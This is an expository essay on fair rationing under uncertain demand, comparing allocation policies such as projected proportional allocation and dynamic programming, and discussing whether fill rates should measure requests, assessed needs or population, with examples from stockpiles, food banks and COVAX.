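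Let $x$ be the amount that the rationer sends to the first town if the storm hits it. At that point nobody knows whether the storm will go on to the second town. If it does, the lowest fill rate is the smaller of $x$ and $1-x$. If it turns out to sea, the lowest fill rate is $x$, because a claimant with no demand counts as fully served. If it misses both towns, the lowest fill rate is 1. For any $x$ of at least one half, the expected minimum is

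$$\frac{1 + x + (1-x)}{3} = \frac{2}{3},$$

and for a smaller $x$ it is $(1+2x)/3$, which is lower. So no policy does better than 2/3. Someone who knew the storm's path in advance would give the first town everything if it was the only one hit and split the supply if both were, which has an expected minimum of $(1+1+\tfrac12)/3$, or 5/6. Both figures include a third of a point for the storm that never lands. Counting only storms that do land, they are 1/2 and 3/4.

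The expected minimum is the same for every $x$ between one half and 1, though the towns would hardly be indifferent.

| Amount for the first town | Expected minimum | First town's expected fill rate | Second town's expected fill rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 7/9 | 7/9 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

The minimum expected fill rate does distinguish between these policies. It is highest, at 7/9, when the first town gets two thirds.

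To generalise this, write $\mu$ for the expected total demand divided by the supply, and $n$ for the number of claimants. If the total demand were certain to equal its expected value, the best possible minimum fill rate would be 1 when $\mu$ is at most 1, and $1/\mu$ otherwise. Manshadi and colleagues use this no-uncertainty level as their yardstick. They prove that the largest fraction of it that any policy can guarantee, whatever the pattern of demands, is

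$$\begin{cases} 1-\dfrac{n}{2(n+1)}\,\mu & \text{if } \mu<1,\\[2mm] \mu-\dfrac{n}{2(n+1)}\,\mu^2 & \text{if } 1\le\mu<1+\frac1n,\\[2mm] \dfrac{n+1}{2n} & \text{if } \mu\ge 1+\frac1n. \end{cases}$$

With four claimants, the guarantee is 0.6 when expected demand equals supply. When expected demand is 2.5 times supply, the guarantee is 0.25, which is five eighths of the ratio of supply to expected demand (0.4). This fraction is lowest when expected demand equals supply, and it falls as the number of claimants grows, but it never goes below one half.

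The proof that no policy can do better when demand is well above supply uses a longer coast. Suppose the storm is equally likely to stop after the first town, the second, and so on up to the $n$th, and each town it hits wants $2\mu/(n+1)$. When the storm reaches a town, the rationer can't tell whether it is about to stop. A policy therefore amounts to a list of amounts $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to hand out for as long as the storm lasts, adding up to no more than 1. If the storm stops after town $\sigma$, the lowest fill rate is at most that town's own, which is $y_\sigma(n+1)/(2\mu)$. Averaging over the $n$ stopping points gives

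$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\sigma=1}^{n}\frac{(n+1)\,y_\sigma}{2\mu}\;\le\;\frac{n+1}{2n}\cdot\frac{1}{\mu}.$$

With four towns that each want the whole supply, $\mu$ is 2.5 and the ceiling is a quarter. Keeping a quarter of the supply for each town reaches the ceiling, because the lowest fill rate is then a quarter wherever the storm stops. Giving everything to the first town also reaches it, because the lowest fill rate is then 1 if the storm stops there, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise. The two policies have the same expected minimum, but the second leaves at least one stricken town with nothing three-quarters of the time. A rationer who finds that gamble unacceptable needs a further criterion besides the highest expected minimum.

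Someone who knew where the storm would stop could reach an expected minimum of 0.52 in the four-town case, about twice what any policy can. With 100 such towns the ratio is about five, and it keeps growing with the number of towns. Manshadi and colleagues therefore measure policies against the no-uncertainty level rather than hindsight. The expected minimum fill rate can exceed that level. If a single claimant is equally likely to want nothing or four times the supply, then $\mu$ is 2 and the level is 0.5, but the expected fill rate is the average of 1 and a quarter, or 0.625.

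### Rules for the person with the stock

The simplest policy is to fix every amount in advance, as the census shipments did. This works badly when the need is concentrated and nobody knows where. If one claimant in $n$, picked at random, has all the demand, a plan that sets aside equal shares gives that claimant only $1/n$ of the supply. Manshadi and colleagues prove that once expected demand is at least as large as the supply, the best plan fixed in advance can guarantee only $1/n$ of the no-uncertainty level, which is 2 percent with 50 states.

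Fixing the fraction instead of the amount is much safer. Under a target fill rate, every claimant gets, say, 40 percent of their demand until the supply is gone. Manshadi and colleagues found that the best target guarantees

$$\frac{\max\{1,\mu\}}{\mu+\sqrt{\mu^2+1}}$$

of the no-uncertainty level, however many claimants there are. The lowest this gets is about 0.41, when expected demand equals supply. Choosing the target is like a shopkeeper choosing a price. A high price earns more if the customer buys, but makes it less likely that they will. A high target gives everyone more if the stock lasts, but if it runs out before the last claimant, the minimum fill rate is zero. Manshadi and colleagues use the mathematics of monopoly pricing to find the worst pattern of demand for the rationer.

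A target works well if total demand is fairly predictable. When expected demand equals supply and the standard deviation of total demand is less than about 0.3 of its average, the best target can guarantee an expected minimum fill rate above one half. But a fixed target can't adjust to what early demands reveal about later ones. Suppose supply is 1 and there are three claimants. The second always wants 1 unit, and the third is equally likely to want 1 or none. The first wants a tiny amount, and its exact size reveals which the third will want. A policy that uses this information reaches an expected minimum fill rate of 3/4, while no fixed target does better than 1/2.

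At the other extreme, the rationer can use the policy with the highest expected minimum fill rate, which a computer can find by dynamic programming. The computer starts with the last claimant, works out the best decision for every situation the rationer might face, and then moves back one claimant at a time. A situation consists of the remaining supply, the lowest fill rate so far and, if demands are related, every earlier demand, because each may help predict later ones. The number of situations can then grow exponentially with the number of claimants. If demands are independent, the rationer can ignore earlier demands, and the number of situations is manageable, though still large.

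The exact solution can also be hard to defend to the claimants, because a trivial difference in demand can greatly change what they receive. In an example from Manshadi and colleagues, with units added here, an official has 300 ventilators. One state needs 401 now, and another is equally likely to need 400 later or none. The exact solution gives the first state 150. If that state needs 399 instead, it gets all 300, so needing two more ventilators halves its allocation. This happens because, as with the two towns, all amounts from 150 to 300 score nearly the same, with less than a thousandth between the highest and lowest scores.

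Lien and colleagues offered a shortcut that looks only one claimant ahead. The rationer sets aside part of the remaining supply for the current claimant and the next one, in proportion to their share of the average demand still to come, then splits it using the current claimant's actual demand and an estimate of the next one's. With 100 doses and average orders of 20, 60 and 120, the first two clinics' part is 40, and the first clinic gets about 10 of those if it orders 20. The policy also never gives a claimant before the last a higher fill rate than the lowest so far, because doing so couldn't raise the minimum and might use up doses that a later claimant needs. The last claimant gets whatever is left, up to their full demand.

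Manshadi and colleagues' own rule, projected proportional allocation, is simpler still. If $s_i$ is what remains when claimant $i$ arrives, the rationer gives

$$x_i = \min\Big\{d_i,\ s_i\,\frac{d_i}{d_i+\text{expected future demand}}\Big\}.$$

This is proportional division with forecasts in place of future demands. Suppose the forecasts for the three clinics are 20, 60 and 120, and the first orders 20 as expected. It gets 10 of the 100 doses. If the second clinic then orders 90 instead of 60, it gets $90 \times 90/210$, or about 38.6 doses, a fill rate of 43 percent. The remaining 51.4 doses also cover 43 percent of the third clinic's order if it orders the forecast 120. If the second clinic's large order is a sign that the third will order more too, the official raises the third clinic's forecast and gives the second less. With a forecast of 150, for example, the second clinic gets 33.75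 doses.

The rule requires only an estimate of the average demand still to come. It never uses up the supply while the rationer still expects more demand, and a small change in one order changes the amounts only slightly. In the example with 300 ventilators, the first state gets about 200 whether it needs 399 or 401.

Manshadi and colleagues prove that projected proportional allocation achieves the best possible guarantee for the expected minimum, given by the three-case formula. It also achieves the best possible guarantee for the minimum expected fill rate, which is $1-\mu/4$ of the no-uncertainty level when $\mu$ is below 1, $\mu(1-\mu/4)$ of that level when $\mu$ is between 1 and 2, and the full level when $\mu$ is at least 2. This second guarantee doesn't depend on the number of claimants, because giving a claimant a proportional share leaves the ratio of expected demand to remaining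 supply unchanged, and filling an order completely can only lower it. New information can raise or lower the ratio, but on average it never rises above $\mu$, so late claimants face no worse prospects than early ones.

With the two towns, the rule gives the first town $1/(1 + \tfrac12) = \tfrac23$, the share that maximised the minimum expected fill rate. On the coast with four towns, it gives out 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 as the storm advances, and the expected minimum fill rate is the full quarter.

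When demands are known, many attitudes to inequality lead to the proportional rule, but under uncertainty they lead to different policies. Manshadi and colleagues consider a family of objectives that runs from using as much of the supply as possible, regardless of who gets it, to maximin on fill rates. Their rule keeps its guarantee for the whole family because an allocation's score under any of these objectives is at least its lowest fill rate. The guarantee is the best possible for maximin, but a different policy might guarantee more for the other objectives.

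### A simulated pandemic

These guarantees cover the worst patterns of demand. Manshadi and colleagues also tested the policies on a more ordinary pattern by simulating an epidemic that spread from one end of a line of four places, each with 1,000 inhabitants. Each place's demand was its peak number of infected people, and the peaks came about three weeks apart. The transmission rate started at a random level and then drifted at random, so total demand varied widely, with a standard deviation about two thirds of its average. Supply equalled average demand, so the best minimum fill rate without uncertainty would be 1. The table gives the average lowest fill rate over 1,000 simulated epidemics, first with an accurate forecasting model and then with two faulty ones.

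| Policy | Accurate forecasts | Demand overestimated by about 25% | Demand underestimated by about 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected proportional allocation | 0.782 | 0.776 | 0.778 |
| Best fixed target | 0.544 | 0.469 | 0.544 |
| Exact dynamic programme | 0.785 | 0.783 | 0.744 |
| Hindsight | 0.831 | 0.831 | 0.831 |

Projected proportional allocation performed within half a percentage point of the exact programme and well above its guarantee of 0.60. The best fixed target was 100 percent, which is first come, first served. A lower target would have protected the fourth place in a severe epidemic, but it would have rationed everyone needlessly in a mild one, and mild epidemics were common enough to matter more. When forecasts were too high, the best target fell to 49 percent and the rationer left 22 percent of the supply unused when someone could have used it. When forecasts were too low,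 the exact programme gave away too much early and in some runs left someone with almost nothing.

The comparison with the exact programme is somewhat encouraging for officials, because a one-line rule did nearly as well as a calculation that needed a million simulated epidemics as input. But supply in the simulation matched average demand, whereas in 2020 the stockpile had sent out 7,920 ventilators when 213 surveyed mayors reported that their cities together needed 139,000. With a shortage that severe, no policy could have produced a decent minimum fill rate, and the choice of policy mostly determines how the shortage is shared. The simulation also had only four claimants, because the exact programme was too slow for many more.

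### Longer queues

Hojny and colleagues ran the larger test in 2025. They optimised the code for the exact programme until it could handle 21 clients, though a run of that size took about two hours on 24 processor threads and more than 100 gigabytes of memory. They then compared it with other policies on 1,800 test cases of 14 to 21 clients, simulating each case 250 times. Clients' demands were independent of one another in these cases, unlike in the epidemic. Supply ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 times expected demand. They call this ratio $R$, although the equation that defines it in the paper gives the inverse.

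They included two more policies. One is a forward version of the exact programme that ignores how earlier clients fared and maximises the expected minimum among the current client and those still to come. The other uses a linear programme to fix all amounts in advance so as to maximise the expected minimum. The table shows the results for 21 clients when supply was below expected demand.

| Policy | Expected minimum fill rate | Minimum expected fill rate |
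|---|---|---|
| Exact dynamic programme | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Projected proportional allocation | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Forward dynamic programme | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Two-client shortcut | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fixed plan | 0.21 | 0.73 |

Projected proportional allocation is still close to the exact programme on the expected minimum, and it is better on the minimum expected fill rate. The shortcut from Lien and colleagues, which did well in their tests with up to six clients, gets worse as the queue grows. Its two scores are almost identical, which means the same client does worst nearly every time. That fits the shortcut's cap on fill rates, which applies to everyone but the last client. None of the first 20 clients can do better than those ahead of them, so the 20th always has the lowest fill rate of that group or ties for it. Manshadi and colleagues considered capping every claimant, including the last,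 in their own rule, but decided against it because it systematically disadvantages late arrivals.

The fixed plan has the worst expected minimum fill rate. It has the best minimum expected fill rate, but only when supply is scarce. When supply exceeds expected demand, its expected minimum is 0.47, against 0.97 for the exact programme, and its minimum expected fill rate is 0.92, against 0.98.

A fixed plan can have a high average fill rate because the average counts quiet days as much as busy ones, even though fewer people come. Suppose a soup kitchen gets 20 visitors on half of its days and 180 on the others. If the food bank that supplies it always covers half of demand, it sends 10 meals on a quiet day and 90 on a busy one, and the average fill rate is 0.5. If the food bank always offers up to 80 meals, the kitchen takes 20 on a quiet day and 80 on a busy one, so the fill rates are 1 and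 0.44 and the average is 0.72. Over one quiet day and one busy day, both policies use 100 meals to feed 100 of 200 visitors, but under the fixed plan each visitor on the busy day is a little less likely to eat.

Liang and Lyu noticed the same effect in their simulations. With enough food for 60 percent of average demand, the lowest average fill rate under their policy was above 60 percent, and it rose as demand became more variable. They present variable demand as an opportunity because it gives the planner more chances to serve agencies when they want little, but this only raises the score. Someone who cares about visitors rather than agency-days should weight each day's fill rate by the number of people who came.

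### Places in the queue

All of these policies treat claimants differently depending on when they arrive. On the coast with four towns, projected proportional allocation gives the first town 0.4 of what it needs, and gives the last town 0.1 if the storm reaches it. The last town still has by far the highest expected fill rate, 0.775 against 0.4 for the first, because the storm misses it three times in four and it then counts as fully served. A resident of the last town could reasonably object that being missed by the storm isn't aid. If we count only the cases in which a town needs help, the rule favours the towns that the storm hits first.

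Hojny and colleagues found that a client's position in the order strongly affected its fill rate under every policy that adapts along the way, even when clients had identical demand distributions. The exact programme often gives the last client a high fill rate, because it is cautious with the earlier ones and has food left over. In Liang and Lyu's simulation of 12 agencies, a fixed target hurt the late agencies, because the early ones got the target and the food ran out before the later ones could get it. When they shuffled the order of visits 1,000 times, the lowest average fill rate varied a good deal under the fixed target but hardly changed under their own policy.

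Hojny and colleagues argue that a client's place in the sequence shouldn't affect its fill rate, and their fixed plan largely achieves this. Clients with the same distribution of demand receive the same amount, and the planner can tell each one in advance how much. But the expected minimum fill rate is low, because the plan can't adjust when a client needs three times as much as usual.

A food bank can also choose the order in which it visits its client agencies. When supply was scarce, all the policies except the two-client shortcut reached their highest expected minimum when the agencies with the most variable demand, relative to its average, came first. This agrees with what Lien and colleagues had found in small cases, and it makes sense because it settles the biggest uncertainties while there is still food to respond with. But how unpredictable an agency's demand is has no obvious connection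 with how much its visitors deserve, so a route that raises the expected minimum might always put the same agency last. A food bank that repeats its round could drive it in reverse every other week. In a pandemic, the spread of the virus determines the order, and the only remedy is to hold back enough stock.

### Debts from one round to the next

Repeated rounds also allow a rationer to correct past unfairness. In Liang and Lyu's policy, the planner first calculates the highest average fill rate that every agency could reach, then tracks each agency's debt, which is how far its average so far falls short of that target. On each round, the truck serves agencies to maximise the sum of their fill rates, weighted by their debts, so an agency that did badly last month comes ahead of one that did well. Liang and Lyu prove that the debts shrink towards zero over many rounds, provided that the target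 is achievable and the pattern of demand stays the same.

In their test, the simplified version of this policy gave all 12 agencies nearly the same average fill rate when demand varied little, almost matching a planner with full hindsight. It left slightly more food on the truck than the fixed target did.

However, the policy can be very uneven within a single round. Suppose two pantries each want 100 meals every week and the truck carries 100. The policy maximises a weighted sum, so it gives all 100 meals to the pantry with the larger debt, and the next week the other pantry gets them all. Both reach the target of one half on average, but every week one of them has nothing to hand out. The expected minimum fill rate is therefore zero, whereas an equal split would make it one half. The debt policy may suit pantries with good storage, but it is unsuitable for a hurricane.

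### The largest shortfall

A driver could try to even out the number of units each community goes short, rather than the fill rate. In *On fairness and efficiency in nonprofit operations*, Ma, Wang and Zheng (2023) measure unfairness by the largest shortfall in units at any community, averaged over the possible demands, and inefficiency by the amount left over at the end. The planner minimises a weighted combination of the two.

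The largest shortfall so far plays the same role here as the lowest fill rate did for Lien and colleagues. Once one community has gone 30 boxes short, leaving the next one 30 short as well doesn't increase the largest shortfall, and it saves food for communities further on. A planner who also cares about leftovers has a reason to give more. The best policy has two thresholds, and the amount it gives a community follows a spoon-shaped curve as the largest shortfall so far grows. It never gives less when the planner has more food on board or faces a larger demand. Ma and colleagues found in simulations that putting even a small weight on fairness improved it a great deal and wasted little extra food. They also found that more variable demand is a reason to load more food if the planner puts little weight on leftovers, and less if the weight is large.

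Counting shortfalls in boxes can leave the smallest recipient with nothing, as it did with the three clinics. Ma and colleagues note that their analysis also extends to fill rates, so a planner can use their way of trading fairness against waste while measuring the fraction of each demand that is met.

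## A fraction of what: the request, the need or the population?

The policies for uncertain demand all divide a claimant's allocation by a number that the claimant reports or an official forecasts. They work the same way whether that number is what the claimant wants, a medical requirement or a head count. But the choice of number determines who counts as worst served, and so who gets the next dose. Anyone who defends equal fractions therefore has to explain what they should be fractions of.

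### Amounts and strengths

John Broome held that fairness requires satisfying claims "in proportion to their strength", where a claim is a duty that someone owes to the person who would receive the good. Needs, property rights and debts of gratitude can all give rise to claims, but Piller points out that many needs don't. Someone who needs an onion for dinner may have a claim on a neighbour they once helped, but not on many other people. Similarly, a hospital that needs ventilators has no claim on another hospital's spares without some further reason, such as an agreement to help each other.

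Broome's formula includes the strength of claims but not their amount. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, argue that nobody can tell how far a claim is satisfied without knowing its amount, so each claim needs one number for its strength and another for its amount. In their example, Romeo owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. He has equal reason to repay each of them, so the claims are equally strong. Paying Abram 10 and Benvolio 30 satisfies half of each claim.

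Leaving out the amount each person is owed can change the answer. Sharadin writes Broome's requirement as a formula in which a person's share is the strength of their claim divided by the total strength of all claims. Abram's and Benvolio's claims on Romeo are equally strong, so the formula gives them 20 each, which repays all of Abram's money and a third of Benvolio's. The philosopher David Morrow reached 10 and 30 another way in 2017, by treating Benvolio's claim on Romeo's money as three times as strong as Abram's. Wintein and Heilmann object that each man then has a claim only to some part of the 40 Romeo has, so Morrow can't explain what is wrong with paying them less than Romeo can afford.

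That matters because Romeo could pay 5 and 15 and keep the other 20. Each claim would be a quarter satisfied, which is as proportional as paying 10 and 30, and so just as fair by Broome's formula. Broome thought Romeo ought to pay more, but as a moral requirement separate from fairness. Wintein and Heilmann treat both requirements as part of fairness. On their account, comparative fairness is about how one person's treatment compares with another's, and absolute fairness is about whether people get what others owe them. If Abram gets 5 of his 20, he can complain of absolute unfairness even though Benvolio also got only a quarter of his claim.

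They also distinguish two types of claim. Abram's is absolute, since he should get the full 20 whoever else is waiting. Suppose instead that Anna and Beta worked on a joint project worth 20, Anna for one day a week and Beta for three. Each has what Wintein and Heilmann call a notional claim, to a part of the 20 that depends on the other's claim. Beta's is three times as strong, so the fair division is 5 and 15, and Anna has no complaint about getting a quarter. But as a group, they have an absolute claim to the whole 20, so whoever divides the money can't keep any of it.

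A fill rate therefore means different things for different claims. Abram's fill rate of one half leaves him 10 short, while Anna's fill rate of one quarter gives her all she is due. The states that draw on the American stockpile, which their taxpayers bought together, look more like Anna and Beta than like Romeo's creditors. Together they can insist that the government distribute the stockpile in an emergency, but each state has a claim only to a share. The size of that share might depend on population, taxes paid or the number of sick people, and we can't tell from a state's request which of these matters.

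Maximising the minimum fill rate takes account of both sides of fairness in the ordinary case. It rejects 5 and 15 because the minimum is only a quarter, and it rejects 20 and 20 because Benvolio's fill rate is a third. But it treats all claims as equally strong. To allow for strength, the rationer can give each claimant a weight $w_i$ and solve

$$\max_{x}\ \min_{i}\ \frac{x_i}{w_i d_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le x_i \le d_i \ \text{ and } \ \sum_i x_i \le s.$$

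If nobody reaches their full demand, the solution is

$$x_i = s\,\frac{w_i d_i}{\sum_j w_j d_j}.$$

The three clinics want 20, 60 and 120 doses, and there are 100. If the patients at the smallest clinic have claims twice as strong as the others', the clinics receive 18.2, 27.3 and 54.5 doses. The fill rate is 91 percent at the smallest clinic and 45 percent at the other two.

The second formula can give someone more than their full claim. Suppose Romeo has 80 and owes 20 to Abram, 60 to Benvolio and 40 to Capulet, and Abram's claim is twice as strong because he needs the money more. The formula gives them 22.86, 34.29 and 22.86. Wintein and Heilmann's absolute priority rule instead gives Abram his 20, then applies the formula to the remaining 60, so Benvolio gets 36 and Capulet 24. Plain weighted maximin also lets Romeo pay 20, 30 and 20 and keep 10, because Abram's weighted fill rate can't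 rise above one half and these payments give all three that rate. Leximin on the weighted fill rates gives 20, 36 and 24.

Comparative and absolute fairness sometimes conflict. If Romeo has 80 and owes money only to Abram and Benvolio, he can repay both in full, but then Abram's stronger claim is no better satisfied than Benvolio's. To keep strict proportion, Romeo would have to pay Abram 20 and Benvolio 30, and keep 30 himself. Brad Hooker, the critic of weighted lotteries, wrote that fairness requires "the greatest possible proportionate satisfaction of claims", which, taken literally, would require this. Wintein and Heilmann find it absurd to underpay Benvolio just to preserve a ratio, so they give absolute fairness priority. That seems right for rationing too, since an official with enough doses for everybody shouldn't hold some back because certain patients have stronger claims.

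The amounts people claim can be disputed even in simple cases. In another of Wintein and Heilmann's examples, Anton sells pizzas for 10 and Bernard sells ice creams for 6, and they offer a joint ticket for 14. Anton sells twice as many of the tickets as Bernard. One could say that each has a claim to part of the 14, with a strength that depends on his price and the number of tickets he sold. This gives Anton 10.77 and Bernard 3.23, but then Anton earns more from a discounted pizza than from one at full price. One could also say that the claims are for 10 and 6 and that Anton's is twice as strong, which gives 10 and 4. Amount multiplied by strength is in the ratio 10 to 3 in both cases, so the results differ only because the second version limits Anton's claim to 10.

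### Stock already in hand

Suppose an official has 40 doses to divide between two clinics that each need 100. One clinic already holds 60 doses, which the official can't take back, and the other holds none. The official could calculate each clinic's fill rate as new doses divided by full need, new doses divided by unmet need, or new and existing doses divided by full need.

| Measure | Doses to stocked clinic | Doses to empty clinic | Need covered at stocked clinic | Need covered at empty clinic |
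|---|---|---|---|---|
| New doses as a share of full need | 20 | 20 | 80% | 20% |
| New doses as a share of unmet need | 11.4 | 28.6 | 71% | 29% |
| All doses as a share of full need | 0 | 40 | 60% | 40% |

Each of these divisions is the maximin choice for its own measure. If the clinics order only what they lack, their orders are 40 and 100. Equal fill rates then give each clinic two sevenths of its order, but the stocked clinic can treat 71 of its 100 patients and the empty one can treat 29.

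To maximise the lowest total coverage, write $h_i$ for the doses that clinic $i$ already holds and $n_i$ for its need, and solve

$$\max_{x}\ \min_{i}\ \frac{h_i + x_i}{n_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le x_i \le n_i - h_i \ \text{ and } \ \sum_i x_i \le s.$$

The empty clinic would need 60 doses to catch up, so it gets all 40. This is the easiest division to justify to patients, because it makes no difference to a patient which shipment their dose came in. But coverage, like the fill rate, doesn't show which clinic's patients are worse off in life.

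The stocked clinic might object that it bought its 60 doses with its own money. Counting them in effect puts them in a common pool, so clinics gain less from preparing for a shortage. Economists study such entitlements as baselines.

The idea comes from cases like the California drought of 2009. The Contra Costa Water District planned to write to each customer with their average water use for 2005 to 2007 and ask them to cut it by 15 percent. Inspired by this, Hougaard, Moreno-Ternero and Østerdal (2010), in *Baseline Rationing*, add a baseline to each claimant's demand, which may represent past consumption, an entitlement or a target. The rationer first assigns everyone their baseline, or their demand if that is smaller. If the supply is more than enough for this, an ordinary division rule shares out the rest according to the demand that is still unmet. If the supply is too small, the ordinary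 rule divides the shortfall among the baselines. With $b$ for the list of baselines (none above the demand), $B$ for their total and $R$ for the ordinary rule, the amounts are

$$x = \begin{cases} b + R(d-b,\; s-B) & \text{if } s \ge B,\\ b - R(b,\; B-s) & \text{if } s < B. \end{cases}$$

If the stocked clinic's 60 doses are its baseline and all 100 doses count as the supply, the equal-awards rule leaves the two clinics with 80 and 20 doses, the proportional rule with 71 and 29, and the equal-losses rule with 60 and 40. These are the three divisions in the table. So choosing a denominator can be equivalent to choosing a rule, although equal losses matches the total-coverage result only because the clinics have the same total need. Hougaard and colleagues also show that equal losses produces the Talmud's rule when every baseline is half the claim.

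The model works with any baseline, so it doesn't determine which ones are fair. Hougaard and colleagues mention hospital departments that receive a budget for a target number of treatments. At the end of the year, the departments share any remaining money for the treatments they provided beyond the target. That baseline is reasonable because someone set the target in advance for a purpose. Past consumption is harder to defend as a baseline. Suppose two households of the same size used 600 and 200 litres of water a day. A 15 percent cut leaves them with 510 and 170. Both have a fill rate of 85 percent, but the first may have to stop watering its lawn, while the second may have to cut back on washing.

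Stovall (2014), in *Collective Rationality and Monotone Path Division Rules*, considers claimants who already hold some of the good that nobody can take from them. The constrained equal outcomes rule makes each claimant's stock plus award as equal as possible, which gives the two clinics 0 and 40. Stovall proves that it is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- Nobody's award falls when the supply grows.
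- Any two claimants who pool their awards and divide them again by the same rule get the same amounts.
- Reducing a claim changes nothing as long as the claim still covers the award.
- If two claimants' claims plus stocks add up to the same total, they end up equal whenever the one with less stock receives enough to catch up.

Under the third condition, which Stovall calls a strong assumption, a claim matters only as a limit on the award, so the rule equalises doses and not fractions of need. Suppose the empty clinic needs 300 doses and 100 arrive. Equal outcomes leave each clinic with 80 doses, which is enough for 27 percent of patients at the empty clinic and 80 percent at the other. Maximising the lowest coverage gives all 100 doses to the empty clinic, which raises its coverage to 33 percent and leaves the other clinic at 60 percent. Equal outcomes make sense when the claimants are individuals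 with similar needs, but not when they are clinics of different sizes.

*Rationing problems with ex-ante conditions* (Timoner and Izquierdo, 2016) extends the equal-awards rule to claimants who differ in initial stock or net worth. Net worth is closer than stock to what Rawls had in mind because it describes a claimant's overall position, not just their supply of one good.

### Wants, needs and what goods do for people

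A rationer can count stock, but need is harder to measure. Suppose three households have to share 300 litres of heating oil, and an assessor works out how much each would need to keep one room at 18 degrees all winter. One family needs 200 litres because their house is draughty, and they ask for 200. Another family needs only 100 but asks for 200 because they like to wear T-shirts indoors. In the third house, an elderly widow needs 200 but asks for 100 because, after many cold winters, she considers the cold normal.

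| Household | Request | Assessed need | Equal fraction of request | Equal fraction of need | Equal amount per household |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughty house | 200 | 200 | 120 | 120 | 100 |
| Family that likes heat | 200 | 100 | 120 | 60 | 100 |
| Widow | 100 | 200 | 60 | 120 | 100 |

Dividing by request gives the heat-loving family more than it needs and the widow less than a third of what she needs. In 1981 the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar objection to the idea that a society should make everyone equally satisfied. He imagined a man, Louis, who deliberately cultivates a taste for expensive things such as plovers' eggs and old claret, and then needs more money than others to be as satisfied as they are. Equal satisfaction would require others to pay for this taste. Dworkin thought that people should start with equal resources and bear the cost of their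 own ambitions.

Dworkin illustrated equal resources with shipwrecked people who each get the same number of clamshells and bid for everything on their island until nobody would rather have anyone else's bundle. Applied to heating oil alone, this would give each household 100 litres, which is hard on the family in the draughty house. Dworkin thought people shouldn't bear the cost of bad luck such as disability, so he added an imaginary insurance market. Society would pay disabled people the amount of cover that people with equal money would typically have bought if they didn't know their own risk. The family would have a case for compensation if the draughty house was all they could find, but choosing it for the view would be closer to Louis's expensive taste for claret, which Dworkin would not compensate.

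The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied in 1989 that what matters is whether the person could have avoided the taste, since many expensive tastes come from upbringing. A food bank faces this question when a family keeps a religious diet that costs more. It could count the diet as a need, but then need includes some of the things the family values, and a medical assessment can't determine which ones.

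A request can understate a need, because people who have little hope of improvement often learn to want less. The economist Amartya Sen thought this a serious problem with judging people's lives by their desires or complaints. Part of his evidence was a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half the widowers but only about one in forty widows reported that they were ill or in indifferent health. Sen didn't think the widows were that much healthier. A relief agency that sent medicine in proportion to complaints would have given them little.

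Sen also objected, in his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*, that equal amounts of a good don't benefit everyone equally. Someone who can't walk may need much more money than others to get around. He criticized Rawls for using primary goods to measure what people have rather than what they can do with it, which Sen called their capabilities.

Allocating equal fractions of assessed need handles this better than Rawls's index does. If need is the amount that brings each person to the same standard, people who need more to reach it get more, so the draughty house gets twice as much oil as the warmer one. But equal fractions of need don't always take people the same fraction of the way to the standard. Sharadin observes that money is usually divisible, but $500 is no use to someone who needs all of $1,000 for a life-saving treatment. A household with 60 percent of its oil can heat the room for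 part of the winter, but a patient with 60 percent of a course of antibiotics may not be cured. For such goods, a fill rate between 0 and 1 can be very misleading.

The fractions also depend on who decides what people need. The assessor in the example chose 18 degrees, and a different temperature could change the proportions between the houses. Medical needs depend on such choices too. Piller considers whether young patients should come before old ones when life-saving treatment is scarce. The young have the stronger claim if people have a claim to a reasonably long life, but age makes no difference if the claim is only to treatment when sick. Broome's theory doesn't settle which claim people have, so someone has to decide that before calculating any fractions.

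An assessor who halves everyone's need doubles every fill rate without giving anyone more, so a high fill rate is weak evidence by itself that people have enough. The division stays the same as long as nobody reaches their full need, but it changes if the assessor misjudges only some people's need. In 2019, researchers led by Ziad Obermeyer found an error of this kind in a commercial formula that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The formula predicted how much a patient's care would cost and treated that as a measure of how sick they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the formula understated Black patients' need. Removing the bias would have raised the Black share of those selected from 18 to 47 percent.

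That is a good argument for checking assessments, but it doesn't show that requests are better. Low spending on Black patients partly reflected how much care they sought and could get, and both would affect requests. Assessors can also look for people who haven't asked, and can judge everyone by one published standard, which claimants can challenge. Assessed needs are harder to inflate than requests. The charge of paternalism has limited force when the assessment only determines someone's share of a common stock, because the family that likes heat can still buy more oil elsewhere.

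Requests contain information that an assessor may lack, for example that a clinic has an outbreak or a broken refrigerator. A rationer could therefore use the smaller of the request and the assessed need. In the example, that brings the family that likes heat down to 100 litres but also leaves the widow at 100. So a request well below the assessed need should prompt a visit rather than simply be accepted.

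These objections apply more to individuals than to clinics. A clinic that orders a dose for each patient has no expensive tastes, so the number of patients is a fairly good denominator, but it leaves out sick people who never become patients. A clinic in a district where few people can afford the bus fare will have few patients and place a small order, and it may report a high fill rate.

### Vaccine by population

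The largest recent attempt to choose a denominator was COVAX, a scheme for buying COVID-19 vaccines jointly and sharing them among about 190 economies. Under WHO's *Fair allocation mechanism for COVID-19 vaccines through the COVAX Facility* (2020), countries would first receive doses in proportion to population until each had enough for 20 percent of its people. A country could ask for less, so its demand was the smaller of its request and enough doses for a fifth of its population. The scheme aimed to raise all the fill rates together.

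The 20 percent came from an estimate of need, roughly the share of the world's population who were health workers, over 65, or at high risk because of conditions such as diabetes. But Gavi, the vaccine alliance that helped run COVAX, acknowledged that this share varies from country to country. Suppose two countries have 10 million people each, with 3 million in the priority groups in the older country and 1 million in the younger one. If each receives vaccine for 2 million people, the older country can protect two thirds of its priority groups, while the younger one can protect all of its own and another million people at lower risk. Giving the older country enough for 3 million people and the younger one enough for 1 million would protect everyone in both countries' priority groups.

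In September 2020, Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, and 18 other experts proposed the Fair Priority Model in *Science*. According to Penn Today, they were responding to WHO's plan to allocate vaccines by population share and to the idea of putting health workers and high-risk groups first. BioEdge reports that Emanuel thinks officials should judge how badly a place is suffering mainly by how many early deaths a vaccine could avert there.

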